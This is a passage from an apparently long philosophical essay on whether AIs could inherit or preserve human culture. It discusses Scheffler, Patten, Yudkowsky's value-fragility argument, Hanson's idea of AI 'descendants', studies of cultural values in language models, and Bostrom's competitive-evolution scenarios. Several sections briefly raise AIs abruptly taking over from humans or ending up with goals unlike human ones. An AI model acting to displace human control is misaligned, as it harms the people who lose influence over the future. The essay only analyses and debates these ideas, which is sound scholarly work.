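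In *Immigration and the significance of culture*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2009) argues that immigration inevitably changes both the newcomers and the society they join, and that trying to stop this by preserving a particular culture is misdirected. He thinks the legitimate way to preserve a culture is to creatively extend its inherited practices, customs, ideals and traditions, so that it survives by changing. On this view, a storytelling tradition is healthier if its tellers invent new stories than if they only recite the old ones.

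These accounts disagree about whether the culture survives in Case A, in which the grandchildren freely give up their language. If members' choices are what matters, as Kymlicka suggests, the culture has only changed its character. For Patten, the answer depends on who brought the grandchildren up. If they went to the neighbours' schools and then worked for the neighbours, they are like Misael's children, and the culture is ending. If their own community raised them in the neighbours' language, the culture continues, much as Irish culture has continued mainly in English. Scheffler's view suggests that the answer depends on whether the grandchildren still build on what they inherited, perhaps by telling the old stories in the new language.

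In Case B, Patten would find no break in the culture if each generation brought up the next. Kymlicka could agree if people chose the changes themselves. On Scheffler's view, the new arts would also have to develop from the old ones, but this is a weak requirement over a thousand years because each generation could extend the previous generation's art until the last art had nothing in common with the first.

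Aaronson described a similar chain in his own life. He told Hanson that he has little in common with himself at age two, but identifies with that child through the selves in between. Such a chain may show that the same person or culture exists at both ends, but not that anything we cared about lasted. Someone who regrets the end of music in Case B therefore regrets the loss of a feature rather than the end of a culture. Patten accepts that a culture can survive without the features people value in it. Machiguenga culture might survive without the rituals that Misael values most, although he could expect to find them more reliably among the Machiguenga than in the town.

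Patten separates cultural descent from biological descent, which matters for Case C. Immigrants of any ancestry can join a culture if its institutions shape them. If training an AI counts as bringing it up, and humans controlled the training, the AIs could carry on a human culture after the last human had died. Even a break might not be final, because Patten thinks people can revive a culture that has no living members by immersing themselves in its language and texts. On Scheffler's view, an AI could not keep a musical tradition alive just by replaying our recordings, though this would keep the songs in circulation. It might keep the tradition alive by writing new songs in it, even if it dropped every old one.

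The political theorist William James Booth objected, among other things, that Patten's account begs the question. In *Cultural Preservation and Liberal Values* (2013), Patten replies that Booth's criticisms miss their target, but the account may still be circular. To know whether members of a culture control a school, we have to know who the members are. Patten can answer that they are the people whom earlier members brought up, but this only moves the question back a generation. That matters little in practice if everyone agrees who the Machiguenga were in 1950.

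A more serious difficulty is that Patten defines a culture by contrast with outsiders, and present human culture as a whole has no outsiders. He also admits that what counts as a culture depends partly on which questions we find important. One person can be Western, American and Californian at once, and in Case A a small culture may end while a larger one that contains it continues. Patten's account therefore leaves Hanson's problem about levels unsolved, because it gives us no way to decide which level to care about.

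### Whether losing one feature can ruin the rest

The discussion so far has assumed that losses add up, so that a future without music is worse by however much music was worth. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that some losses are far worse than this. He claims the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it reliably inherit human morals in detail, along with what he calls metamorals, roughly the standards by which people revise their morals.

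Yudkowsky's main example is boredom, our desire not to do the same thing repeatedly. He imagines a mind that has almost every human value except this one. It finds one highly optimised experience and replays it forever. The experience might be wonderful by human standards, but he thinks a future made of nothing else would be almost worthless. A second mind wants to feel that it has made discoveries or helped friends, but doesn't care whether it really has. A third makes genuine discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. He isn't sure this third kind of mind is possible.

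Suppose, in an example that is not Yudkowsky's, that a future has ten valuable features, each scored from 0 to 1, and that every score starts at 1. Losing one feature completely reduces the value of the future from 10 to 9 if that value is the sum of the scores, but from 1 to 0 if it is the product. Small losses also matter more in the product. If every score falls to 0.9, the sum falls from 10 to 9, but the product falls from 1 to about 0.35.

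Yudkowsky says that more than one "single blow" could destroy all value, but he doesn't claim that losing any given feature would do so. Nobody has shown that music or any other part of culture is critical in this way, and hip hop surely isn't, since people lived worthwhile lives before it existed. History is less helpful for judging music in general, because every well-studied society has had some.

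Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* picks sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three qualities whose loss would most reduce the future's expected value. It adds that we might even want to be friends with an alien species that independently evolved just these three. This is in some tension with his demand for detailed inheritance, because such aliens would have inherited nothing from us. It also suggests that much of what makes a future good could exist without any present human culture.

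Yudkowsky says he has no problem with a galactic civilisation of strange beings who pursue pleasures he can't begin to empathise with, and that this is what the future looks like "if things go right". He could therefore accept Case B if its people still had the underlying values. His argument supports protecting some very general features, near the top of the ladder or above it, rather than specific ones like today's music.

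Yudkowsky argues that a mind could succeed without boredom. It would have to try new things to avoid getting stuck, but only until it found a good option. After that, it could repeat the best thing it had found. Humans want novelty for its own sake, which he regards as a peculiarity of how we evolved. He makes a similar point about people who would welcome any strange and interesting future. Their taste for the strange and interesting is itself a human value, and a mind that wanted only paperclips wouldn't share it.

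### Whether the argument condemns every changed descendant

In a 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Hanson argues that their reasoning would condemn any changed descendants, including human ones. The same objection applies to the fragility argument. Hanson also disputes their premises. He expects joy and happiness to be common, and he doubts that a mind's training is no guide to what it will later want. He also thinks that people might have a long time to react to what AIs do and reward the behavior they like, instead of losing all influence early.

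Commenters on Hanson's essay disagreed about how predictable such changes are. Yudkowsky and Soares had used ice cream, sucralose and sex with contraception as examples of human desires that nobody could have predicted from natural selection. Falk Lieder thought all three were predictable, because evolution gave animals rough detectors for useful things such as energy-rich food, and new products can set those detectors off. Erich Grunewald replied that this doesn't explain more complex behaviour such as poetry, comedy, chess and monasticism. If he is right, much of what people now want to protect was an unpredictable result of evolution. That may make unpredictability less frightening, although we are judging the result with tastes that the same process gave us.

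Hanson's title, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, overstates the view he is attacking. Yudkowsky accepts any amount of change if people's deeper standards guide it. But this doesn't fully answer Hanson, who thinks that competition and circumstance, rather than anyone's standards, have driven most changes in human values. So Yudkowsky needs some other reason to treat human descendants differently from AIs.

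Some of the people Hanson has talked to say the difference is speed. He answers that human culture also changes values quickly, and that he doesn't see why clock time should matter. If AIs live through a thousand years' worth of events in one year, their values may change no more per event than ours do. He is right that speed doesn't make the result worse, since a world without boredom would be just as empty if people took ten thousand years to reach it. But speed affects whether anyone can prevent that result. Aaronson worried about an abrupt takeover partly because people would have much less chance to influence whatever replaced them. Hanson told Mowshowitz that change won't outrun our ability to adapt. But when Mowshowitz asked who "we" were, Hanson answered "whoever are the dominant actors in the economy", which won't reassure people who expect those actors to be AIs.

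AIs could also have a much wider range of minds than humans. Hanson sees less difference here than his opponents do, because culture makes humans quite pliable. He suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares think culture matters little compared with DNA. Anthropologists have found great variety among human cultures, but that variety may still have firm limits. People have worshipped very different gods and organised their families in many ways, but no known society has been content to repeat one experience for ever. If our brains make us want novelty, the people of Case B will probably want it too, whatever has happened to their music. We have no comparable record for AIs.

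Still, the full range of possible minds may be the wrong thing to consider. Aaronson pointed out that nobody knows how to define a random point in the space of values, and that what matters is which AIs people are likely to build. Those AIs learn from human writing, so they start out close to us. Hanson agrees that they start close but expects them to become very strange later. He expects the same of digital copies of human brains, and sees no obvious limit to how strange those could get. So the wider range of possible AI minds is a partial answer to Hanson, but only while our descendants keep brains much like ours. If the people of Case B redesigned their brains, they could lose boredom as easily as an AI could.

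Lantz suggests a better answer, that people who fear AI worry mainly about catastrophes, meaning states in which a civilisation gets stuck, rather than drift. Most cultural changes do not leave a civilisation stuck. Hebrew had no native speakers for many centuries, but people revived it as an everyday language because some of them still wanted to speak it. A mind that had lost all desire for novelty would have no such motive to recover that desire. This difference distinguishes a future without boredom from ordinary cultural change without assuming that humans are safe and AIs are not. Lantz notes that Hanson also fears a way of getting stuck, a regime that stops people from ever leaving Earth.

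## Whether AIs can inherit a human culture

In Case C, humans dwindle away and AIs trained on their records go on making music. If those AIs really carry on human music, much less is replaced than it seems, and someone who wants to protect our culture may have little to complain about. Hanson thinks AIs will literally inherit our culture, because they will be our descendants.

### Hanson's argument

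Hanson takes his broad sense of "descendant" from the general theory of selection, in which DNA is a special case. Things that tend to cause later things like themselves spread wherever they can. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* he describes three ways a thing can do this. It can last, since its future version resembles it. It can make other existing things more like itself. Most importantly, it can cause new things that resemble it. A teacher whose pupils pick up her way of arguing has descendants among them, although none carries her DNA.

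In Quillette he says that people are making AIs express and value our cultural features because they want AIs to share their world. He says those AIs will tend to pass the features on when they help build better AIs.

Hanson defines descendants so broadly that he has to say which ones matter. If you kick some pebbles and they knock other pebbles in the same direction, the pebbles are technically your descendants, but they share few features with you and friction soon stops them. An avalanche and the cascade in a nuclear bomb last longer, but both end. A computer virus copies itself, and one that could also alter its copies might start a much longer lineage. He also counts novels, which depend on humans to reproduce.

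Hanson says the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit more of our features, most need our support, do least harm to our other descendants, and are likely to spread widely in many circumstances. He expects advanced AIs to meet these criteria well, because they are already inheriting nearly everything in our culture that they can.

But the criteria can conflict. The AIs of Case D might spread across a galaxy but inherit little from us except engineering. A village choir that trains one new singer a year inherits a great deal, needs support and harms nobody, but it won't spread. Hanson doesn't say how to weigh the criteria against each other, and someone who cares about singing would choose the choir. His definition also treats a surviving culture as its own descendant, so it gives no reason to prefer AIs who carry on our music to humans who do.

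### From descent to reasons

Readers who commented on Hanson's post objected that people rarely care about descendants merely as descendants. They love particular children and grandchildren, and they feel something for humanity because of traits that humans share. One comment added that calling AIs descendants doesn't show that we should feel about them as we do about human descendants. This seems right, because a family term can apply without the feelings or duties that go with family, as when lawyers call one company the parent of another.

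Adoption counts partly in Hanson's favour. Adoptive parents love their children as much as other parents do, without having passed on their DNA, so DNA can't be what gives the ordinary notion of a descendant its moral weight. But adoptive parents also feed, teach and worry about a particular child. People who raised a particular AI in a similar way might come to owe it something similar. That obligation wouldn't extend to every later thing we caused to resemble us.

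Another reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, asked how people would feel if all of Earth's descendants were to come from a single family of a different ethnicity and culture. AIs can likewise be the descendants of only some people. By Hanson's definition, a Machiguenga storyteller has descendants among the AIs only to the extent that her stories, or others like them, influenced the AIs.

Hanson also argues that natural selection favours creatures that are wary of rivals living alongside them but indulgent towards their descendants, even very different ones, so fighting AIs for being strange would be "a huge evolutionary mistake". Even if he is right about what selection favours, people have no general reason to do whatever would spread their instincts. Selection would favour a man who donated to every sperm bank that accepted him, but men who don't donate needn't regret making an evolutionary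 mistake in that sense.

The point works better as a reply to people who fear AIs instinctively. If the instinct evolved to deal with rivals, and AIs that don't exist yet are not rivals, then the instinct is a poor guide to them. But weakening a reason to oppose AIs doesn't provide a reason to favour them, and someone who would miss human music may not be relying on that instinct. The reply also stops working once powerful AIs exist and compete with people for the same things, because they will then be both descendants and rivals, and Hanson's two habits will lead people to opposite responses.

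### Whether human roles produce human values

Hanson's most important claim for the question about culture is that AIs will value art and liberty as well as express them. He supports this mainly by arguing that developers will design AIs to think and act roughly like humans so that they fit into social roles made for humans. Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, finds this "under-argued". He thinks Hanson moves too quickly from the premise that AIs will learn to fit the human economy to the conclusion that their values will resemble ours.

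People often fill roles without sharing the values behind them. An undertaker can conduct a faultless Catholic funeral without believing any of it. Employers pay for what people do and have little reason to care what they believe unless it affects their work.

Hanson could answer that humans often acquire values by filling roles. For example, a child says "thank you" for years before she feels grateful. But her brain readily turns habits into attachments, and it is an open question whether training does anything similar to an AI. Carlsmith also notes that Hanson expects the AI future to keep some legacies of the present, and asks whether we will care about the ones it keeps. It might easily keep double-entry bookkeeping but lose lullabies, for example.

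AIs also might not pass on what they inherited. *Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) cites research by Shumailov and colleagues on *model collapse*, in which models trained repeatedly on AI-generated data gradually lose the complexity of the original human data. Developers can limit this by keeping human writing in the training data. In Case C, though, no humans would be left to write more, so each generation of AIs would have to go back to the old records or add something of its own.

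### Four grades of inheritance

"Inheriting a culture" can mean at least four things. Suppose a village has a tradition of wedding songs. An archive *stores* the tradition if it holds recordings of the songs. A machine *reproduces its outputs* if it can generate new songs that the villagers can't tell from their own. A singer *takes part* in it if she sings at the weddings, where other people answer her, comment on her singing and expect her back next year. Someone *cares* about it if they would make some effort to keep it going and would see its end as a loss.

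These grades don't always occur together. A retired singer who has moved abroad may care about the songs but no longer take part, and a bored cousin may take part without caring.

The AI researcher in Vox who expected the human spirit to live on through training data was describing storage, or at most reproduction. Scandinavian runes are also stored and reproduced, although people no longer use them for everyday writing.

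Schmer-Galunder's argument helps distinguish reproducing a culture's outputs from taking part in it. She uses the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example of a rapidly contracting eyelid, which might be a twitch, a wink or a parody of a wink. An observer can tell which only by knowing what the people involved mean by it. She also describes the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's account of cockfights in Bali, where two owners might bet equal sums at even odds although one bird was plainly outmatched. This was a foolish way to make money, but the men were betting to show their allegiances and save face.

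An AI could learn all this by reading Geertz and then explain the betting better than most visitors to Bali, but it still wouldn't have allies in the village or any face to save. Schmer-Galunder holds that values emerge through social practice and that nobody can simply extract them from behaviour. If so, an AI can't acquire a village's values just by copying what the villagers say and do. But her argument doesn't rule out AIs taking part in a culture. AIs with lasting reputations and ties, to humans or to one another, might develop practices of their own, and the AIs of Case C would have many generations to do so. The resulting values might be quite unlike the ones in the records.

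### Which grades need consciousness

Storing a culture doesn't require consciousness, since a library can do it. Neither does reproducing at least its simpler outputs, since a music box can play a tune. It is less clear whether taking part in a culture requires consciousness. If the singer at a wedding turned out to have no inner experience, the guests would still have heard the song, but the bride might feel that nobody had really sung to her.

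Caring has two senses. An AI cares about songs in the *functional* sense if it protects them, spends resources on them and chooses them over other things it could have. It cares in the *felt* sense only if it would feel their loss. The AIs in Case C care in the functional sense, but the case doesn't specify whether they feel anything.

In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) consider how much would be worth saving even if the successors felt nothing. They propose artificial successors as a fallback in case climate change or an incurable virus dooms humanity slowly enough for people to prepare. Their model is Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother wants a robot to learn her sick daughter's behaviour so thoroughly that it can replace the girl if she dies. Humanoid robots would likewise study particular people and reproduce their posture, voice, knowledge,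 affections and tastes. Other robots would start from average human psychology, with selected traits added.

Lavazza and Vilaça accept that successors without consciousness would preserve only part of what is valuable in a world of conscious humans. They think this part would still have more than instrumental value, because the robots could behave morally and might even restart sentient life. They also expect that "human culture would continue to produce its effects". It would, but a culture can have effects long after people stop growing up in it, as ancient Rome's does.

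The robots would also inherit an edited culture. Lavazza and Vilaça want a machine-learning algorithm to choose which traits and which people to copy, because they doubt that any assembly could agree. They want the new society to resemble ours with as few of its flaws as possible, and they favour friendly, cooperative behaviour, though they concede that a society may also need some toughness. An algorithm with those instructions might leave out unfriendly parts of our culture, such as insult comedy. They ask whether the successors would do better with varied or uniform values and cultures, but give no firm answer, so much would depend on whoever trained the algorithm.

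The philosopher Alexandre Erler replied in *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024). He treats the proposal as a kind of insurance policy and worries that the effort might be better spent on preventing extinction. Some theories of well-being hold that knowledge, excellence and friendship are good for people apart from any experience of them, so unconscious successors might have these goods too. Erler also doubts that the goods would be worth much without any experience. He thinks few people would want extra years of life as a kind of sleepwalker, even one who wrote an ambitious novel, if nobody could ever consciously read it.

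The sleepwalker example concerns what a life is worth to the person living it, but a tradition might be valuable without being good for anyone in particular. Another of Erler's examples avoids this problem. He imagines a world of systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for playing board games, including equivalents in science, morality and culture. Each takes its field further, but no conscious being ever notices. He doubts that such a world contains much value. Someone who thinks a cathedral on an empty planet is better than bare rock might disagree, but even they would probably admit that the cathedral lost something when the last worshipper died. Erler concludes that the case for artificial successors would be much stronger if they were conscious.

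In *After Interregnum, Indra's Net*, Chakrabarti asks whether a world without people would lack art. He assumes that a universe containing only computation for industry, economic optimisation and colonisation would not be valuable, and suggests that art could make it more valuable. He then asks why superintelligent AIs would make art. Humans seem to have developed it partly because it helped them attract mates, bond with their groups and pass ideas on to the young. AIs presumably wouldn't reproduce sexually or need long childhoods. A single planet-sized mind might have nobody to communicate with, and several minds might let each other inspect their code, leaving them little use for ambiguous forms of communication such as poetry.

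Chakrabarti also offers reasons why superintelligent AIs might make art anyway. They might simulate the humans who created them, much as people visit museums or honour their ancestors. They might make beautiful things for aliens they expected to meet, or create for no reason beyond something like pleasure. Evolution often gives old traits new uses, and art has already served religion, trade and philosophy. He tentatively concludes that the human taste for making things without a purpose may well carry over to these AIs.

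If he is right, Case D is less likely, but the AIs might still have inherited nothing from us. Octopuses and humans both have camera-like eyes, although their common ancestor did not. Similarly, AIs that built monuments for their own reasons would have art that they had not inherited from us. Under Hanson's definition, their art would be a descendant of human art only if human art had caused the resemblance between the two.

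### Which cultures language models reproduce

Researchers have begun to measure storage and reproduction, the two lower grades of inheritance, in the large language models behind AI chatbots. Many compare a model's answers with people's answers to the World Values Survey, which covers religion, family, politics and work in many countries.

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 of these questions to four models under 13 combinations of language and country. Each model got the questions in the local language under four conditions: with no country named, with a statement that the user came from the country, with an instruction to answer as a person from there, and with a request to predict how such a person would answer. The table shows how much closer the model's answers were to those of the people surveyed in that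 country than its answers to the plain question in English, with distance measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Negative numbers mean that the answers were further away.

| Model | Language only | User's country named | Role-play | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
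| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Three of the four models came closest to these countries' values when they predicted what somebody else would say, rather than answering as themselves or playing a role. They evidently contained more information about those values than their other answers showed. For GPT-5.4, prediction reduced the average distance from 0.343 to 0.270. The distance could not reach zero, because the model gave one answer at a time and people within a country disagree. The gains were largest on topics such as religion and gender roles, while questions about democracy and trust in institutions remained difficult.

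Other surveys show uneven results across countries. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) describes a study by Liu, Kaneko and Chu of seven models and 64 countries. The models matched people best in the United States, Chile and Northern Ireland, and worst in Egypt, Myanmar, Libya and Bangladesh. Czolgowski and Iyasele also tested an American, a Polish and a Chinese model on 63 demographic profiles from those three countries. No model did best on its home country, and the Chinese model's worst result was for China. The Chinese model was also the smallest, which may explain some of its poor showing, but the result is still evidence that a model built in a country doesn't necessarily reflect the people there.

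They then gave the Polish model extra training on the five profiles it had matched worst. Its average error fell by 16.8%, but the training moved some of the error from one group to another. The worst-matched profiles changed from elderly Americans to elderly Chinese people.

Extra training can also make cultures look more alike. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, trained six small open models on survey answers from 14 countries, then had them play people with particular nationalities, ages and levels of education. Every model came closer to the real answers on average, but the simulated people from different countries became much harder to tell apart. On a measure of how much answers differ between countries, real people scored 37.9. The models scored between about 17 and 31 before training and below 11 afterwards. One version of Google's Gemma-2 scored 0.5, meaning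 it gave almost the same answers for every country.

Zhang and colleagues found that the models had learned to give the most common answer. When asked how often they attended religious services, 39% of the real respondents chose the most popular of seven answers, and the trained models mostly converged on it. A model can improve its average score this way while losing every minority view within a country. The models were small, so the results don't show how the largest ones would respond to the same training.

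Models' factual knowledge of cultures is also uneven. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) reports on CulturalBench, a 2025 test by Chiu and colleagues with 1,696 questions about topics such as food and greetings in 45 regions. Humans scored 92.4%, while models scored between 28.7% and 61.5%. Newer models may do better. But *MSQA* (2026), which tests local knowledge in 11 languages, found that models still had substantial gaps and often gave confident answers to questions about unfamiliar cultures. It warns against mistaking fluency in a language for understanding of a culture. Its own coverage is also uneven, since it leaves out Arabic, Hindi, Swahili and Turkish. *CulturALL* (2026) adds that storing facts about a culture is different from applying them flexibly in real situations. For example, a guest may know to refuse a host's first offer of food but still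 misjudge when to accept.

Music models have similar problems. *Bias beyond Borders* (2025) found that they struggled with regional genres, and that some of their attempts at those genres sounded closer to pop and rock. In *Who Gets Heard?*, Mehta, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) give the example of models distorting ragas, the melodic frameworks of Indian classical music. If the AIs of Case C descended from systems like these, they might play rock passably but get ragas wrong for a million years.

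All this weakens Hanson's claim that AIs are inheriting nearly everything in our culture that they can, or at least shows how much the qualifier "that they can" excludes. A model can learn less from a culture that left few recordings, or little writing in widely used languages. Better data could close many of these gaps while people still live in these cultures and can correct the models' mistakes.

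But even a perfect score would not show that a model cared about a culture. When a woman tells an interviewer that religion is very important to her, her answer is evidence that she cares because it usually goes with behavior such as fasting, giving money and arguing with her son about prayers. A model that has learned to match survey answers would say the same thing whether or not anything mattered to it. It can answer as a Jordanian one moment and an Argentinian the next. Low scores don't show indifference either, since people can love their culture's songs and sing them badly.

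Better evidence would come from what an AI did when nobody asked it to perform or rewarded it for performing. If the AIs of Case C kept up the wedding songs for centuries, even when this set back their other goals, they would care about the songs in the functional sense, though an observer still couldn't be sure they felt anything when they sang.

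## How technological change could eliminate cultural features

AIs that kept up wedding songs at the expense of their other goals would be at a disadvantage against AIs that didn't. If the AIs that didn't keep them up multiplied a little faster, the songs could disappear even though nobody disliked them or decided to give them up. Bostrom described this mechanism two decades ago, mainly for copied human minds.

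### Bostrom's two scenarios

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) argues that life could keep getting more complex and intelligent while losing everything we care about. He doesn't predict a bad future, but he argues that nobody has good evidence about whether competition will push life in that direction. Some people expect evolution to keep producing better things because it has already produced minds, language and reason. Bostrom calls this the Panglossian view, after the optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*.

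In Bostrom's first scenario, technicians learn to separate the abilities of *uploads*, or emulated human brains, and sell them as modules. An upload rents an arithmetic module to do its accounts instead of knowing arithmetic itself. It then hires a language module to express its thoughts, and finally an executive module to manage its personal life. Some uploads prefer to keep doing these things themselves, but they are less efficient and gradually lose out. The result may be a very sophisticated economy that contains no conscious beings. Bostrom objects that nobody is left to benefit from the wealth, not that machines have replaced biological humans.

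The scenario depends on how well the modules work separately. An arithmetic module may have to fit the language module beside it, and both may have to fit the executive module, so the most efficient combination could be roughly a human mind. Bostrom accepts this possibility but sees no compelling reason to count on it.

In his second scenario, the workers stay conscious but no longer do anything for its own sake. Humour, love, dancing, conversation and sport come from dispositions that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. In a different environment, the most successful workers might be those who spend their lives working non-stop to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". This scenario is more troubling than the first for someone who cares about culture, because the workers might have loved music if they had had any.

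People have time for such pastimes now because most live well above subsistence, which Bostrom thinks may be temporary. Average income rises only while the economy grows faster than the population. The human population grows slowly because children take many years to grow up and couples often want few of them. Uploads and AIs could copy themselves almost instantly, and Bostrom suggests that a population of uploads might double in days. No economy could keep up, so average income would fall until a typical copy earned barely enough to keep running. A copy that spent part of its time writing poetry might then lose its hardware to one that spent that time working.

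Art might survive even this if it worked as advertising. Only a fit peacock can carry the burden of a large tail, so the tail is hard-to-fake evidence of fitness, and some biologists explain human wit and music in the same way. Bostrom doubts that this would save them, partly for reasons that Chakrabarti also gives: uploads wouldn't need to attract mates, and they could prove their qualities by letting others inspect their minds. Banks already judge a borrower more by his accounts than by an expensive watch. Future minds might also compete through displays that have little value in themselves and little to do with beauty, as Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest did when they publicly destroyed their own wealth at potlatches.

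In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Sotala fears that technology will eliminate nearly everything people have in common. He draws an analogy to a 1967 experiment in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman put a strand of viral RNA in a dish with the raw materials for copying it, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a new dish. The strands that copied fastest took over. After 74 generations, the RNA had shrunk from 4,500 bases to 220, because it no longer needed the parts that had helped the virus survive. Sotala thinks technology will similarly remove the limits that keep human traits useful. For example, people who could edit their own desires might make themselves slightly more contented on a bad day, and then slightly more again. He expects those who refuse such changes to lose out to those who accept them.

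But the short strands won only because Spiegelman supplied everything they needed to replicate. Strands that can do nothing but replicate outcompete all others where replication is the only task, but these could not have infected anything or survived outside a dish. In a complex economy, a worker that can do only its present task may be just as helpless when that task changes.

### How a small disadvantage adds up

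A feature doesn't have to be a great burden to disappear. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that 99% of a population makes music, and that music takes a little time away from reproducing. For every 100 offspring or copies that a group of non-musicians leaves, an equally large group of musicians leaves 99. The ratio of musicians to non-musicians then shrinks by 1% every generation. It starts at 99 to 1, and for the musicians' share to fall to 1% it has to reach 1 to 99, which is 9,801 times smaller. The number of generations, *n*, is the solution of 0.99^*n* = 1/9,801:

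*n* = ln 9,801 / −ln 0.99 ≈ 914

| Generations | Musicians' share | Time at 25 years a generation | Time at one week a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 97.3% | 2,500 years | 1.9 years |
| 457 | 50% | 11,400 years | 8.8 years |
| 914 | 1% | 22,900 years | 17.5 years |

With human generations, the decline would take 2,500 years, which is too slow for anyone to notice, and much else would happen before the musicians became a minority. If each generation lasted a week, the same decline would take less time than a child needs to grow up.

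A small subsidy that adds one musician for every 99 would stop the decline, because the two groups would then reproduce equally fast. The subsidy has to equal 1% of the non-musicians' descendants. If it instead added 1% to the musicians' own descendants, they would leave 99.99 for every 100 left by non-musicians, and the decline would continue about a hundred times more slowly, over some 92,000 generations.

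The calculation assumes that the disadvantage never changes, both groups have generations of the same length, the population is large enough for luck not to matter, and musicians' offspring always make music while nobody else's do. The last assumption is the least realistic for culture, since people pick up music from friends and strangers. If half a percent of non-musicians' offspring took up music in each generation, the musicians' share would settle at 50% instead of falling towards zero. So a feature that puts its holders at a disadvantage can last if it is attractive enough to outsiders.

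The table also gives shares, not numbers. If non-musicians doubled every generation and musicians nearly doubled, the number of musicians would keep growing while their share fell toward zero. Bostrom distinguishes two ways the kinds of mind he values, which he calls *eudaemonic*, might be outcompeted: they might lose their resources and die out, or they might survive in undiminished numbers but become an ever smaller part of the whole. He calls the second outcome a disaster too, because others would have used up matter and space that could have supported worthwhile lives. That objection is about how much good the future contains, so someone who only wanted flamenco to survive would have no reason to share it.

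### Bostrom's remedy

Bostrom considers two ways to prevent his scenarios. Society could stop the ruthless competitors from arising, but this seems hopeless to him, because new combinations of modules would have unpredictable effects and some people alive today would gladly give up leisure to multiply. Alternatively, a government could change what success depends on by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that keep their human range of interests. It could set the tax high enough for these minds to thrive, while modules would still do the jobs they were most useful for.

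People who love music pay for it themselves now, but this might not be enough to preserve it without a government's help. Bostrom argues that powerful competitors might rob them, openly or by influencing legislation, and that their own tastes or their children's might change. There is also a free-rider problem. A million people may all want music to exist in the distant future, but each knows that her own contribution will make almost no difference and spends the money on something else. The music then disappears, although all of them would have preferred to save it.

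A single country couldn't solve this for long. If it spent part of its output on subsidies while its rivals spent everything on growth, they would overtake it, and it might foresee this and drop the subsidies early. Bostrom concludes that only a *singleton*, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution. It could be a democratic world government, a stable alliance, a superintelligent machine, a dictatorship, or even a moral code that everyone shared and enforced. He admits that a singleton might also make an oppressive regime global and permanent, which later generations would have good reason to resent. Sotala expects any attempt to control evolution to fail.

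The need for a singleton depends on how large a disadvantage a cultural feature creates. In the illustration, a country that gave up 1% of its growth could keep its music for thousands of years if generations stayed as long as human ones. Bostrom considers the problem urgent because copying would be fast and because he assumes that what we value would be a net disadvantage.

### Whether useful features would survive

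Hanson disputes that assumption in *Play Will Persist*, a post on Overcoming Bias. His book *The Age of Em* describes an economy of uploads ("ems") who earn little more than subsistence, and many readers feared that music, teasing, stories and sport would vanish from such a world. He replies that foragers, farmers and many animals also lived near subsistence and played a great deal.

Young animals use an estimated 2 to 15% of their daily calories on play, and it can be dangerous. The biologist Robert Harcourt watched southern sea lions attack 102 seal pups and kill 26, 22 of which had been playing in shallow pools just before the attack. Hanson reasons that a behaviour so widespread, despite the energy it uses and the danger it brings, must have large benefits. Play lets animals practise familiar skills and discover new ones. Among people, it also builds trust, settles status and lets them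 say indirectly what would be awkward to say outright. Ems would still need play for all these purposes.

A reader objected on Overcoming Bias that animals play partly because more foraging would gain them nothing. A lion that has eaten can't store another zebra, so it gives up very little by taking time off, whereas an em could turn almost every spare hour into income. Another reader called this a crazy description of most animals, and the seal pups do suggest that play can be very harmful. But the objection does identify a real difference, since an em could save what it earns from extra work.

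Scott Alexander, in his review of the book, expected employers to keep removing whatever interfered with work until ems were "lobotomized and drugged until they become effectively inhuman". Hanson replies in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that this shows too little respect for how human minds work. He argues that breaks make even motivated workers more productive, that a wandering mind notices problems a concentrated one misses, and that love and friendship help people form alliances. These traits arose because they helped our ancestors compete, so he expects new employers to repair and reuse them instead of starting from scratch. He adds that an em economy would copy workers like Alexander, a psychiatrist who also writes long essays.

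Copying weakens Hanson's argument that ems would keep human traits. A comment on the post notes that copies of an improved em can take over a whole industry, so the em need not persuade its colleagues to change. A company that found a version which did the same job with 10% less processing power would have strong reason to use it. Traits that help only a little would have to survive a far more thorough search for savings than any human employer has made. Hanson is confident only about the early em era, not the indefinite future.

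His defence also has the same weakness as his remarks about laughter. It protects the function of a cultural feature and not the particular feature, so it gives no support to someone who wants to keep cricket.

Hanson also replies that larger economies can support more specialised tastes, so a richer future should have room for more kinds of art. Econlib makes a similar case about trade. Metal carving knives and acrylic paint helped poor artists around the world, and Western buyers supported Jamaican reggae and Navajo weaving. Countries became more alike, but people within each country had more to choose from. This is good evidence that contact with a richer culture can help local art, but it doesn't show that the same would happen if the customers were AIs with no interest in that art.

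Early choices can also last because later systems depend on them. The hour still has sixty minutes because Babylonian astronomers counted in sixties, although the last speakers of their language died about two thousand years ago. But such legacies last because changing them would be inconvenient, so Carlsmith's question of whether anyone will care for the surviving legacies remains open.

### Hanson's warning of cultural drift

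Bostrom fears that competition will become too strong, while Hanson has in recent years grown alarmed that it has become too weak for much of culture. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, an outline of a talk he gave at the 2024 Manifest conference, quotes him as saying he is "scared, because this is a really big fundamental problem".

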